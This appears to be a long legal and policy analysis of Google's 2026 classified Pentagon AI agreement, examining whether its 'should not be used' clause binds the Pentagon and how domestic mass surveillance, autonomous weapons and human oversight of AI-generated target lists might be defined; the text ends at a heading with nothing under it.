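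The rest of the statement lists the uses Google wanted people to picture: logistics, cybersecurity, diplomatic translation, fleet maintenance and the defense of critical infrastructure. The employees' letter had not objected to fleet maintenance, but permission for any lawful purpose also covers mission planning and weapons targeting. Crider called the arrangement responsible because Google was providing access to its commercial models on "industry-standard practices and terms". Turner replies that such terms are standard partly because Google agreed to them.

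Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, wrote to staff on the same day. He defended the company's defense work without directly confirming that the contract existed, according to *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (Miller, 2026). This is consistent with Turner's recollection that Google never announced the contract internally. Walker argued that staying engaged with governments "will help democracies benefit from responsible technologies" (Financial Times, quoted in techyes, *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations*).

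Only a paraphrase of the memo's wording on the limits is available. *Google Defends Pentagon AI Work as 600+ Employees Urge Ban*, from the aggregator Particle.news, reports that Walker told staff Google's AI should not serve domestic mass surveillance or "fully autonomous weapons" without human oversight. The word "fully" may be Particle.news' own. If it is Walker's, he described a narrower category to employees than the contract does. The verb is again "should not". In the remarks the press reported, neither Crider nor Walker said that the Pentagon "may not" or "will not" use Gemini in these ways.

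### What has come out since

The Pentagon made its own announcement in a War Department press release on Friday 1 May. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the morning's release listed seven companies, including Google, and that the office of the Pentagon's chief technology officer added Oracle later that day in a post on X, so some accounts still give the number as seven.

The announcement confirms that Google has an agreement to deploy its AI on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, the second of which covers top secret and other highly sensitive information, according to DefenseScoop. It describes the permitted use as "lawful operational use", a fourth variant of the phrase. The Pentagon published no contract terms, and its release contains nothing on surveillance, autonomous weapons or human oversight. Nor does the release mention the consensus between the private and public sectors that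 Google had invoked three days earlier. In it, the Pentagon credits the companies with a shared belief in developers who "enable the full and effective use of their capabilities" for its missions, which is closer in spirit to the safety-settings clause than to the restricted-uses clause.

Press releases rarely set out contract terms, and this one covered eight companies. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon policy adviser now at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, read it more generously, telling DefenseScoop that the emphasis on lawful use acknowledged some of the public's anxieties. But the Pentagon did not respond to the publication's request for more information, and it was unclear even which of the eight companies were already authorized to operate on the classified networks.

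The largest release of documents so far came in September 2026, through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit that The Intercept brought with help from the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The release included more than 400 pages on the Pentagon's contracts with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, many of them heavily redacted. The Google papers show a closer relationship than a software sale. Google agreed to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, brief it on how adversaries use AI, take part in tabletop exercises (simulated scenarios worked through in discussion) and lead seminars on "responsible AI". Google did not comment on the documents.

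The documents the government has produced do not include the amendment that Google signed on 27 April. The only classified deployment they cover is OpenAI's. In September, The Intercept was still waiting for the government to produce the equivalent documents from the other companies. Senator Elizabeth Warren has also asked for the text. No copy of Google's amendment appears to have become public by early December.

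OpenAI's February amendment has a section headed "System Oversight". The Intercept found no such section in any of the Google or xAI documents it received, but those documents did not include Google's classified amendment. The finding therefore compares OpenAI's terms for classified networks with Google's terms for earlier work, and Google may have an oversight section that nobody outside has read. Even a successful request for the amendment might not reveal that section, because the government blacked out OpenAI's entire oversight section, along with descriptions of what the Pentagon was buying under the later amendments, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

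## What "should not be used" obliges the Pentagon to do

The restricted-uses clause probably gives Google nothing it could enforce, because its only words about the Pentagon's conduct are "should not be used". Outsiders know the wording through press reports. Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* quotes the most, saying the models are "not intended for, and should not be used for" the named purposes. The Next Web quotes the clause's subject as "the AI System", and Reuters quotes its opening as "the parties agree". These accounts all appear to come from The Information's unnamed source, but Google's public statement used the same verb.

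### The clause phrase by phrase

The phrase "the parties agree that" makes the statement a joint one, where Google could have made it alone about its own product, but it doesn't determine whether the statement creates a duty. Two companies can agree that one of them shall deliver steel by Friday, which creates a duty, or that steel prices are volatile, which doesn't.

"Is not intended for" describes a purpose, and sellers often use the phrase to protect themselves. A software company may state that its program is not intended for running a nuclear plant, so that a customer who uses it for that anyway has a weak claim if it fails. That customer has ignored a warning but usually has not broken a promise. The phrase could protect Google in the same way. If Gemini chose a wrong target with no human supervising it, Google could answer that both sides had agreed the system was not meant for this.

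A statement of intention also describes what the parties intend when they sign. If Pentagon officials were already planning to use Gemini for domestic mass surveillance on 27 April, the statement was false, and Google might argue that they had misled it into signing. If they changed their minds a year later, the statement would still have been true when they made it.

The rest of the agreement may make its purpose harder to determine. According to The Intercept, the July 2025 contracts with all four AI companies included plans to refine models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems". If the April amendment changed Google's July contract, as seems likely, that language and the restricted-uses clause are now in the same agreement. The two are compatible, because an autonomous system can be a supply truck, and the clause does not rule out autonomous weapons under appropriate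 human oversight. But Google could not easily argue that military autonomy in general was outside the agreement's purpose.

Any duty would therefore have to come from "should not be used for". The phrase doesn't name who should refrain, but that hardly matters, since the Pentagon and its contractors are the only users on a classified network. OpenAI's amended contract doesn't name the user either, but it uses "shall not" instead of "should not".

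### How contracts mark a duty

American contract drafters normally use "shall" or "must" for a duty, as in "the contractor shall deliver the software by June". "Shall not" and "may not" express prohibitions. "May" gives permission, and "should" expresses a recommendation or an expectation. "Will" usually makes a promise, but it can also just describe what someone expects to happen.

The Pentagon draws these distinctions in MIL-STD-961, its standard for writing defense specifications. The standard reserves "shall" for binding requirements, assigns "should" and "may" to nonmandatory provisions, and allows "will" for the government's declarations of purpose. It covers technical specifications, so it does not govern an agreement like Google's. Still, people who buy technology for the Pentagon work with such specifications all the time and are unlikely to write "should" without noticing that it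 is not binding.

The government's rewrite of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which began in 2025, follows the same pattern. George Mason University's *FAROut August 25, 2025* (2025) reported that the drafters were replacing about 1,000 instances of "shall" and "must" with words like "should" and "may", or deleting them, to give contracting officers more flexibility. SmallGovCon (2026), a blog on government contracting, notes that the proposed rules also replace "shall" with "must" or "will" in plain-language edits that the drafters did not intend to change any requirement.

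Even so, removing a mandatory verb doesn't always end a duty. The Nash & Cibinic Report (2026) examined whether imperative sentences deleted in the rewrite had taken requirements with them. One deletion, in the rules on emergency purchases, removed only the instruction to make a decision within a reasonable time, and the underlying requirement survived elsewhere in the text. Another ended the duty to insert a provision about financial statements in certain solicitations. A court would likewise have to read Google's agreement as a whole. The "should" in this clause looks deliberate if the agreement uses "shall" for every other duty, but Google has a better argument if the agreement elsewhere uses "should" for things that are plainly compulsory.

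### Charlie Bullock's argument

The lawyer Charlie Bullock, who does research at the Institute for Law and AI, objected to the verb on X soon after the terms leaked. Transformer quotes his post, and The Decoder reports the conclusion he drew. The argument runs as follows:

1. "Should not be used for" means something different from "shall not" or "will not be used for".
2. "Should not" imposes "no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon".
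3. A use named in the clause would therefore be unwelcome, but it would not breach the contract.

Some Google researchers reached much the same view. Alex Turner complained of "aspirational language with no legal restrictions" in a post on X reproduced by Fortune (2026). Andreas Kirsch, another DeepMind scientist, wrote of "meaningless weasel words", according to Transformer. Neither was writing as a lawyer. The Decoder attributes the criticism to "legal experts", but Bullock is the only expert it cites on the verb itself. The other expert in the article, Amos Toh of New York University's Brennan Center, is concerned with what counts as human oversight.

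Bullock is right that "should not" differs from "shall not", and the Pentagon's dealings with OpenAI support him. Tillipman quotes the language that OpenAI announced in early March, under which its system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of Americans. She finds other weaknesses in that sentence, but "shall not" is the ordinary way to write a prohibition. Less than two months later, the Pentagon signed "should not" with Google on nearly the same subject. A contract with another company is only indirect evidence of what Google and the Pentagon meant, but it shows that the Pentagon was willing to use the stronger verb at least once. Bullock's other comparison, with "will not", is slightly weaker because "will" can express a plan, although most judges would probably read "the Government will not use" as a promise.

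The difference between "should" and "shall" does not by itself show that there is "no enforceable obligation." "Should" could be weaker than "shall" and still require something, such as a good reason for acting otherwise, which is roughly how the FAR defines it.

Bullock's conclusion also matters only for lawful uses. The agreement permits "any lawful government purpose", so an illegal surveillance program would fall outside the permission whatever the restricted-uses clause meant. Bullock points out that domestic mass surveillance and autonomous targeting can both be lawful in some circumstances. Google would need a prohibition to rule them out in those circumstances.

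### The FAR's definition of "should"

*FAR Overhaul*, the government's online text of the rewritten Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), defines "should" in Part 2 as an "expected course of action or policy" to follow "unless inappropriate for a particular circumstance". "Shall" "denotes the imperative", and the entry for "must" refers the reader to "shall". "May" is permissive, but "no person may" prohibits the act described.

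The rewrite of the regulation nearly dropped the definition of "should". An early version of the new Part 2 defined only eight terms, according to PubKGroup, a publisher of government contracting news. On 28 October 2025 the FAR Council, the body responsible for the regulation, announced in *FAR Overhaul Model Deviation Text Updates for Parts 2 and 52* (2025) that it had added all the definitions from the existing regulation, including "should", with changes to match the rewrite. The rewritten text began as a temporary model for agencies to adopt, and nearly all of them did. The council began the formal process of making it permanent on 23 June 2026, with a first batch of proposals that included Part 2, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026).

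Under the FAR's definition of "should", the restricted-uses clause binds the Pentagon more than Bullock suggests. Officials would be expected to keep Gemini out of domestic mass surveillance unless doing so was inappropriate in a particular case. They would depart from the clause if they ignored it altogether, but not if they had a reason for setting it aside. The definition does not specify who judges whether that reason is good enough, and Google would struggle to claim that role because the agreement denies it any veto over lawful operational decisions.

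The FAR's definition of "should" does not apply automatically. It fixes the word's meaning within the FAR, and Part 2 also provides for agencies to incorporate its definitions into their solicitations and contracts by reference. Google's agreement is probably an other transaction agreement, outside the FAR, so the definition would govern only if Google and the Pentagon had written it in. Google could still offer it as evidence of how people in federal contracting use the word. The comparison is reasonable because the FAR mostly uses "should" to guide government officials, and the restricted-uses clause also concerns what officials do. But the Pentagon could easily answer that one line in the agreement would have adopted the definition, and that a judge has little reason to supply that line if it is missing.

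One of the June proposals, on bid protests, closely parallels Google's wording. In a bid protest, a company challenges the award of a contract to a competitor. The law firm Schwabe summarizes the new section 33.100(e) as stating that protests "should not be used" by incumbent contractors to disrupt the handover to a successor, or to win extensions, when the protests have no reasonable prospect of success. Schwabe reads this as a change of "tone and posture rather than a new bar", because the rules on who may protest, when and on what grounds are unchanged, so an incumbent can still file a hopeless protest. Google's agreement is similar, since its permission for any lawful purpose still allows what the "should not" discourages.

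### How courts have read "should"

Federal judges usually treat "should" as advice, but they have disagreed about it, sometimes when reading the same text. A note in the federal sentencing guidelines once said that the sentence for a crime committed on probation or supervised release "should" run after the sentence for violating the terms of release. In 1995, the Ninth Circuit in *United States v. Bernard* and then the First Circuit in *United States v. Gondek* read this as an order to judges. The note's stated purpose supported that reading, because it was to impose an additional penalty for the violation, and letting the two sentences run at the same time would defeat it.

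The Second Circuit disagreed in *United States v. Maria* (1999). It held that judges kept their discretion, reasoning that "should" ordinarily recommends a course of action, while "shall" requires one. The Third and Tenth Circuits later agreed. In 2003 the Sentencing Commission, which writes the guidelines, settled the dispute in favor of discretion.

*Qwest Corp. v. FCC* (2001) is more useful for Google's clause because it shows how the surrounding text can give force to a "should". Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) that it "shall" base its policies on a list of principles, each describing what "should" happen, such as the availability of good telephone service at affordable rates. The Tenth Circuit held that "should" does not by itself carry the obligation of "shall". The FCC could balance the principles against one another, but the statute's "shall" still required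 it to base its policies on them. The leaked parts of Google's agreement contain no comparable requirement. If another part requires the Pentagon to use Gemini consistently with the agreed purposes, the analysis would change considerably.

In 2007, as part of a project to improve the style of the civil rules, federal rulemakers changed the instruction that courts "shall" grant summary judgment in a clear case to "should". They restored "shall" in 2010, explaining in a note that the stylistic edit had risked changing the legal standard. But drafters don't always use these verbs consistently. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg remarked in *Gutierrez de Martinez v. Lamagno* (1995) that legal writers sometimes use, or misuse, "shall" to mean "should", "will" or even "may".

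None of these cases involved a contract. Judges reading a statute or guideline try to work out what the drafters wanted other people to do, but with a contract they ask what the two parties agreed to. That difference helps the Pentagon, because Google has plenty of lawyers and could have insisted on a clearer word before signing.

### The best case for giving the clause some force

Google's most natural argument would start from "the parties agree", because two people who agree that something should not happen have usually settled how they will behave. The details of the clause support this reading. It covers target selection and makes an exception for appropriate human oversight and control, which would be unnecessary if the clause only stated an opinion. But careful wording is just as useful in a public statement, and Google's spokesperson repeated most of this wording within a day. The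 exception could also be left over from an earlier draft with a stronger verb. If so, it would show that the Pentagon had refused to be bound.

A second argument relies on the familiar rule that courts prefer a reading that gives meaning to every part of a contract over one that leaves a part useless. The Federal Circuit, which hears appeals in most contract disputes with the government, took this approach in *NVT Technologies v. United States* (2004). Google could argue that the clause is useless if "should not" restrains nobody. The Pentagon would reply that even aspirational wording is useful, because it records a shared purpose, gives officials some guidance and helps protect Google from blame if they ignore it. A binding reading would also weaken another part of the contract, because "any lawful government purpose" would no longer cover every lawful purpose. Courts often let a specific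 term override a general one, but Google would first have to show that "should not" forbids something.

Federal contracts also carry an implied duty of good faith and fair dealing, which bars each party from destroying what the other reasonably expected to get from the deal. Google could claim that it expected its models would not be used for domestic mass surveillance, and that it agreed to the other terms partly for that reason.

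In *Precision Pine & Timber v. United States* (2010), a dispute over suspended logging contracts, the Federal Circuit held that the implied duty of good faith cannot add to the duties in the written contract or contradict its terms. Four years later, in *Metcalf Construction v. United States*, the court rejected an overly narrow reading of that decision but still tied good faith to the bargain the parties had made. An expectation based on "should not" is weak support for a claim when the agreement permits any lawful purpose. The duty might help Google more if officials lied to it, for instance by denying that a surveillance program they were running used Gemini.

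Google has a further problem if a court finds the clause ambiguous, because judges sometimes read an ambiguous term against the party that drafted it. In government contracts that party is usually the agency, but The Information reported that Google proposed the limits on surveillance and weapons. The rule matters less when two well-advised parties negotiated the wording together, so it might not decide the case. A court would probably look at the drafts first. If they showed that Google had proposed "shall not" and the Pentagon had struck it out, Google would have little basis left for arguing that "should not" is binding.

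Bullock's reading is therefore more likely to be right. At best, Google could realistically hope for a modest duty on the Pentagon to take the clause seriously and have a reason before departing from it. The FAR's definition somewhat supports such a duty, and *Qwest* shows how a separate "shall" could create one, but Google would need to rely on parts of the agreement that no outsider has read.

### One surveillance program under three wordings

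Suppose the Pentagon uses Gemini to build profiles of millions of Americans from location records and other personal data bought from commercial brokers. Assume that the program is lawful, both sides would call it domestic mass surveillance, and nobody claims the human oversight was appropriate. Assume too that Google finds out, which it might not on a classified network.

If the agreement had read "shall not be used", Google could claim a breach. The Pentagon would point to its permission for any lawful purpose, and Google would answer that the parties had made a specific exception to it. The no-veto clause would not obviously defeat the claim, because asking a court for a remedy afterwards is different from stopping an operation. The remedy might still be disappointing, because Google would have been paid for the use and its losses, such as reputational damage and the resignation of some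 researchers, are hard to price.

A breach would still give Google its own legal complaint. Tillipman makes this point in Washington Technology about OpenAI's contract, which ties its limits largely to existing law. A company generally cannot sue to protect other people's Fourth Amendment rights, but it can argue that the government broke a promise to the company, and it may then be able to end the contract. Under a plain "shall not", Google could make that argument even if the surveillance was lawful.

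Without the clause, Google would have no claim under the agreement, because the agreement permits any lawful purpose and the program is assumed to be lawful. Google could still complain to officials or decline to renew the agreement, as it did with Project Maven, but it would be objecting to a use it had agreed to allow.

Under the actual wording, "should not be used", Google could tell the Pentagon that the program went against what they had agreed, ask for an explanation, and perhaps argue that good faith required one. If Google sued for breach, it would probably lose. The clause would still help Google if someone tried to hold it responsible for the program's mistakes, since it could show that both parties had declared the system unsuited to such work.

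The clause might also help Google resist a request to change the model. If a filter stopped Gemini from compiling the profiles and officials asked Google to help adjust it, Google could argue that its duty to assist does not cover a use the parties had agreed was not intended. Bullock reads that duty more broadly, as apparently requiring Google to remove any technical safeguard that blocks a lawful purpose. On his reading, Google would have to help even if the parties had agreed that Gemini should not be used for that purpose.

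## What counts as domestic mass surveillance and as an autonomous weapon

Even a binding "shall not" would restrict the Pentagon only in the two named uses, domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and no report of Google's agreement includes a definition of either. A court that treated the whole restricted-uses clause as binding would still have to settle a point of grammar and then decide what each term covers.

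### What "without appropriate human oversight and control" qualifies

The clause ends with "without appropriate human oversight and control". In eWeek's quotation, this phrase comes right after "autonomous weapons (including target selection)", and it may qualify only those words or surveillance as well. If it qualifies only weapons, the clause rules out domestic mass surveillance even with human oversight. If it qualifies both, the clause allows the Pentagon to conduct mass surveillance of Americans with appropriate human oversight.

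Almost every surveillance program involves people. An analyst reads the output, a supervisor approves the next step and a lawyer reviews the program once a year. If that counts as appropriate oversight, and the oversight condition applies to domestic mass surveillance as well as autonomous weapons, the clause excludes little surveillance beyond fully automated programs.

Journalists have read the sentence differently. Common Dreams wrote that the deal excluded "domestic surveillance without human oversight and control", which applies the oversight condition to surveillance. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal and walked away* summarized the limits as no mass surveillance, and no autonomous weapons without human oversight.

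American courts have no fixed rule for such sentences. In *Lockhart v. United States* (2016), the Supreme Court applied the closing words "involving a minor or ward" only to the last of three listed crimes. In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), it applied a closing phrase about number generators to both verbs before it, partly because a comma set the phrase apart. The published versions of Google's clause have no comma before "without", which slightly favors the weapons-only reading. But both cases concerned statutes, and a judge interpreting a contract would care more about what the parties meant.

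In ordinary usage, though, the condition about human oversight would apply to both surveillance and weapons. If a sign says that a pool should not be used for diving or racing without a lifeguard, swimmers need a lifeguard for both. The better argument for limiting the condition to weapons is that "human oversight" is a stock expression in debates about autonomous weapons, whereas surveillance law relies on warrants, court orders and limits on keeping data. Google and the Pentagon probably had weapons in mind, but the Pentagon could reasonably argue from the text that surveillance is allowed with human oversight. Putting weapons first and surveillance last would have removed the doubt.

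### Which analysis of Americans' data the law allows

Each word in "domestic mass surveillance" can be read in more than one way. "Domestic" could refer to people inside the United States or to Americans anywhere. "Mass" could describe the number of people whose records a system examines or the much smaller number it singles out. "Surveillance" could mean only watching people as they act, or also studying records that someone else gathered. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) defines "electronic surveillance" mainly in terms of intercepting communications and using monitoring devices, so buying data from a broker generally falls outside it.

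US law mostly regulates how the government obtains information, and places far fewer limits on how it analyzes what it already holds. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and often requires a warrant. FISA generally requires a court order to intercept the communications of someone in the United States for intelligence purposes. The Posse Comitatus Act generally keeps the military out of civilian law enforcement, but it doesn't stop the military from gathering intelligence for its own missions.

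Executive Order 12333, signed by President Reagan in 1981, permits intelligence agencies to collect listed categories of information about Americans under rules that the attorney general approves. The Pentagon issued its version of those rules, Manual 5240.01, in 2016. It covers the department's intelligence components, including the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Defense Intelligence Agency. They may deliberately collect information about an American if it fits one of the categories, such as foreign intelligence or publicly available information, and they reasonably believe they need it for an authorized mission. They must also consider whether the volume or sensitivity of the data calls for extra safeguards.

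None of these rules forbids bulk analysis itself. When they were written, a shortage of analysts could be expected to limit what agencies did with a large collection, but a model like Gemini weakens that expectation. Fortune identifies AI's ability to combine scattered data points as the central surveillance concern. A location record, a purchase and a public post may each reveal little, but software that joins them for every person in a database produces something close to a file on each person.

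### Location data, intercepted messages and public posts

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government generally needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over a week or more of a customer's location history. The Stored Communications Act limits when phone and internet companies can voluntarily give customer records to the government. Neither rule plainly covers a broker that gathers locations from phone apps and sells them. In January 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden's office that it did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant for data it bought. The agency kept records of devices in the United States in a separate database, and on five occasions in two and a half years it had given staff permission to search them. The House passed a bill to restrict such purchases in April 2024, but the Senate did not.

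The practice seems to have continued. Warren (2026) wrote to Hegseth on 6 July that the department "regularly acquires vast commercial datasets" containing Americans' personal data. New York University's Brennan Center lists data brokers among the sources that the Maven Smart System searches for people and objects of interest. Under the manual, information that the public can buy counts as publicly available, which makes it easier to collect. However, a feed that a broker sells only to governments may not qualify.

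If Gemini searched the location history of every American phone in such a database and listed the owners who had visited a particular mosque or union hall, most people would call that domestic mass surveillance. The search might also be lawful if the Pentagon could tie it to an authorized mission, and a binding clause would then stop the Pentagon from doing something the law allows. If an analyst asked only where one suspected spy's phone had been, the Pentagon could fairly say that this was not mass surveillance because it had watched one person, even though the database is just as large.

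Messages collected for foreign intelligence are a harder case. Section 702 of FISA, a temporary power that Congress has repeatedly renewed, lets the government compel American companies to help collect the communications of foreigners abroad. The government may not target Americans, or target a foreigner as a pretext for reaching a particular person in the United States. But when a targeted foreigner writes to someone in Ohio, the government lawfully acquires both sides of the exchange, which intelligence agencies call incidental collection. (Warren also uses the term, more loosely, for purchased data.) The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, stores much of this material.

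If Gemini summarized one foreign target's correspondence, few people would call that domestic surveillance, even though some of the correspondents were American. But if officials had it read all the stored communications and list every American who had discussed a certain protest, the foreign origin of the collection would matter much less. Existing safeguards may not adequately cover such a request. Section 702 requires special procedures for a "query", which it defines as the use of one or more terms to retrieve communications. An official could argue that a model reading everything in order has not used a search term. A court might well reject that argument, but Congress wrote the definition with keyword searches in mind.

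Public posts get the least legal protection because people generally can't claim privacy in what they publish. The manual prohibits intelligence components from collecting information about Americans solely to monitor activities that the First Amendment protects. The word "solely" makes this a weak limit, since an official who scans posts for threats to a military base has another purpose. The manual also does not count online material as collected if an employee only looks at it without copying, saving or using it. The Privacy Act of 1974 limits the records a federal agency may keep on how individuals exercise First Amendment rights, with exceptions that include authorized law enforcement.

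Under Google's clause, the Pentagon could argue that reading published posts isn't surveillance. The argument is plausible when a public affairs office counts complaints about a base, but much less so when a model scores millions of named people for hostility to the military. If the human-oversight phrase also covers surveillance, even the scoring might be allowed once an analyst had checked the highest-scoring names.

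Alex Turner tried to settle such questions in advance in the proposal he circulated at Google and later published as *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*. Its test, which does not use the word "surveillance", is whether the AI turns bulk data into profiles or risk scores of people not already identified as subjects of investigation. The test expressly covers purchased data, social media activity and Americans' messages acquired incidentally, whether or not an agency considers the data "collected". It allows aggregate statistics but would prohibit the location search, the protest list and the hostility scores.

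The Pentagon would certainly object that Turner's definition makes it harder to find people whom intelligence agencies don't yet know about, such as the unidentified members of a spy ring. Agencies search bulk data partly for this purpose. Turner would require a judge's order before individual analysis of anyone in the United States, and that order is hard to get for someone who hasn't been identified. People who consider such searches legitimate will find his rule too strict. Google avoids the disagreement by leaving the term undefined in its clause.

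Congress might set its own rule. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the Senate's draft of the annual defense bill would ban using AI or autonomous technology to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. These verbs cover much more than "mass surveillance". But Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) says the draft's surveillance protections are less specific than those in other Democratic proposals.

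### Directive 3000.09 and "appropriate" human judgment

The Pentagon defines autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapon systems, which it first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a white paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), quotes the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon system as one that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets without "further intervention" from a person. A semi-autonomous system may find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator and help rank them, but it attacks only those the operator has selected.

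The directive bans neither kind. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must review many new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The Arms Control Association notes that this phrase has lacked a clear definition. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning depends on the weapon and the situation, and said that human judgment does not require manual control. A commander can exercise it by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon.

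If "appropriate" has the same meaning in Google's contract, the clause gives Google little more than a promise that the Pentagon will follow its own policy. The Pentagon would already consider any weapon that had passed its review to have an appropriate level of human involvement.

Google's wording differs from the directive's in a way that could help the company. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, Britain uses "appropriate human oversight", NATO refers to "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and 42 states have called for "meaningful human control". The United States has long preferred "judgment" to "control", yet the Pentagon reportedly accepted "oversight and control" from Google. A lawyer for Google could argue that "control" requires someone who can redirect or stop the weapon after launch, and that good judgment beforehand is not enough. The Pentagon would answer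 that "appropriate" qualifies "control" as well.

Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) claimed in March that Hegseth's January memo had "apparently removed" the directive's human-judgment requirement. This was probably an overstatement, since Warren and the Arms Control Association both still treated the requirement as current policy in July. The more serious change came on 5 June, when President Trump told the Pentagon to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI and to update the directive within 90 days, according to Small Wars Journal. The deadline was 3 September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new version.

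If the clause takes its meaning from Pentagon policy, and the parties did not specify the version in force when Google signed in April, officials could change what counts as appropriate by updating the policy, without asking Google to amend the agreement.

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee moved in the opposite direction, with a version of the defense bill that would make the human-judgment requirement law. Operators would need ways to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and the military would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, credit Senator Mark Kelly with the provision on lethal force, while the Arms Control Association traces most of the text to a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The committee did not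 oppose autonomous weapons, and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

The House Armed Services Committee's version would have the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning and target selection. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute told Air & Space Forces Magazine that this would be a "big change" (*Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*), which suggests that the directive largely doesn't cover AI-generated target lists today.

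Neither version had become law by mid-October, when Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, compared a bill that the full House had passed with a Senate bill that had cleared only committee. A week later, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to include robust limits. Warren's letter states that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons in war.

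### Does oversight require a person before each shot?

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center argues that "appropriate human oversight" doesn't necessarily require a person between the identification of a target and the order to fire, according to The Decoder's summary of his comments to The Information. The Decoder adds that the Pentagon has not ruled out fully autonomous weapons.

Specialists often describe human involvement in terms of a loop. With a human in the loop, the weapon stops and waits for approval. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while someone watches and can intervene. With the human out of the loop, nobody can correct it in time. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites a definition of on-the-loop weapons as robots that choose and attack targets "under the oversight of a human operator" who can overrule them. "Oversight" is thus an established word for an arrangement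 in which nobody approves individual shots.

Toh is therefore right about that word. Google's best answer to him is the phrase "and control", but a supervisor with a working stop button has some control too. The Pentagon could even place the human role earlier. A commander might limit a weapon to one stretch of sea for two hours, let it attack only warships, and consider that appropriate oversight of everything it did there.

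The Pentagon has serious reasons for wanting this latitude. According to Reuters, it wants to preserve "all flexibility in defense". ARI favors stricter limits, but its paper sets out the military case fairly. For decades, the Navy's Phalanx gun and Aegis combat system and the Army's Patriot missile battery have been able to fire without a person approving each shot. They defend against missiles that may arrive within seconds, so requiring approval for every shot could get the crew killed. An enemy could also defeat a drone that has to wait for permission by jamming its link to the operator.

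These arguments are strongest for defensive weapons with a narrow task, and Gemini is not one. ARI points out that older systems follow fixed rules that engineers can trace, while a trained model may fail without warning when conditions differ from its training data. It also argues that people are least able to catch mistakes in the conditions that make autonomy attractive, such as speed and lost communications. The need to shoot down missiles automatically is a good reason to keep "appropriate" flexible in a policy that covers every weapon, but a poor reason to leave it undefined in a contract for a language model, where the parties could have written an exception for missile defense.

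### A ranked target list approved in seconds

Gemini cannot fire a weapon by itself, so the autonomous-weapons clause is most likely to be tested when Gemini produces a list of targets for a person to approve. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) reports that the US military used language models in Iran to identify and prioritize targets. If Gemini ranked 500 possible targets and an officer approved each one after two seconds, approving the whole list would take about 17 minutes.

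Under Directive 3000.09, this is probably a semi-autonomous process, because a person makes the final selection. The clause expressly covers "target selection", so it may help Google more, depending on how the contract uses that term. The 2012 directive defined it as the determination that a target is to be engaged. In that sense, the officer selects the targets and Gemini only nominates them. Google would do better to argue that two seconds is too short for appropriate oversight, whoever formally selects the targets.

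ARI has proposed a "five-second rule," under which Congress would require at least five seconds for a human decision before any autonomous lethal engagement. A commander could waive the rule for a necessary mission but would have to notify Congress, and defensive systems that must respond faster would be exempt. ARI argues that with less time, an operator under pressure tends to trust the machine and approve its decisions without evaluating them. The paper cites research suggesting that people need about three seconds to gain even a minimal understanding of a situation, and that extra time keeps helping until about seven.

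The evidence for setting the minimum at exactly five seconds is thin. One of the two studies behind it measured how quickly drivers in a laboratory took in a traffic scene. An officer deciding whether a building is a barracks or a school needs to consult other intelligence, and five seconds is hardly enough time to do that. A five-second minimum would also have allowed an engagement that ARI itself cites as too fast for real control. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet after its operator had less than ten seconds to act.

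ARI accepts that its figure is a minimum and that time alone guarantees nothing. A second friendly-fire shootdown in the same war illustrates this. The Army had ordered Patriot crews to keep their launchers on standby so that firing would take a deliberate human step. A tactical director ordered launchers made ready, intending only to prepare, and the system engaged automatically. More time would not have helped someone who didn't know, or had forgotten, that the order would let the system fire.

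Applying the rule to the list of 500 would lengthen the officer's work from 17 minutes to about 42. The rule might not apply, because ARI wrote it for autonomous engagements and here a person approves every target. Its advantage over "appropriate," which sets nothing measurable, is that an inspector could check compliance with a clock.

Other proposals look at the officer's whole task. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) would require the speed and scale of a system to stay within its users' "cognitive capacities". Turner's framework would reject any system that produces too many recommendations, or produces them too fast, for people to genuinely evaluate each one, even with a person nominally in the chain. Reviewers would consider how many recommendations each person handles and how long they spend on each, given its complexity. Two seconds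 per target would almost certainly fail both tests. It should probably fail under Google's clause too, if "control" has any real meaning, but the Pentagon could reply that officers had checked the model's accuracy beforehand and that the list contained only military equipment in open desert. That might be a good reply, depending on the facts.

### The drone swarm contest

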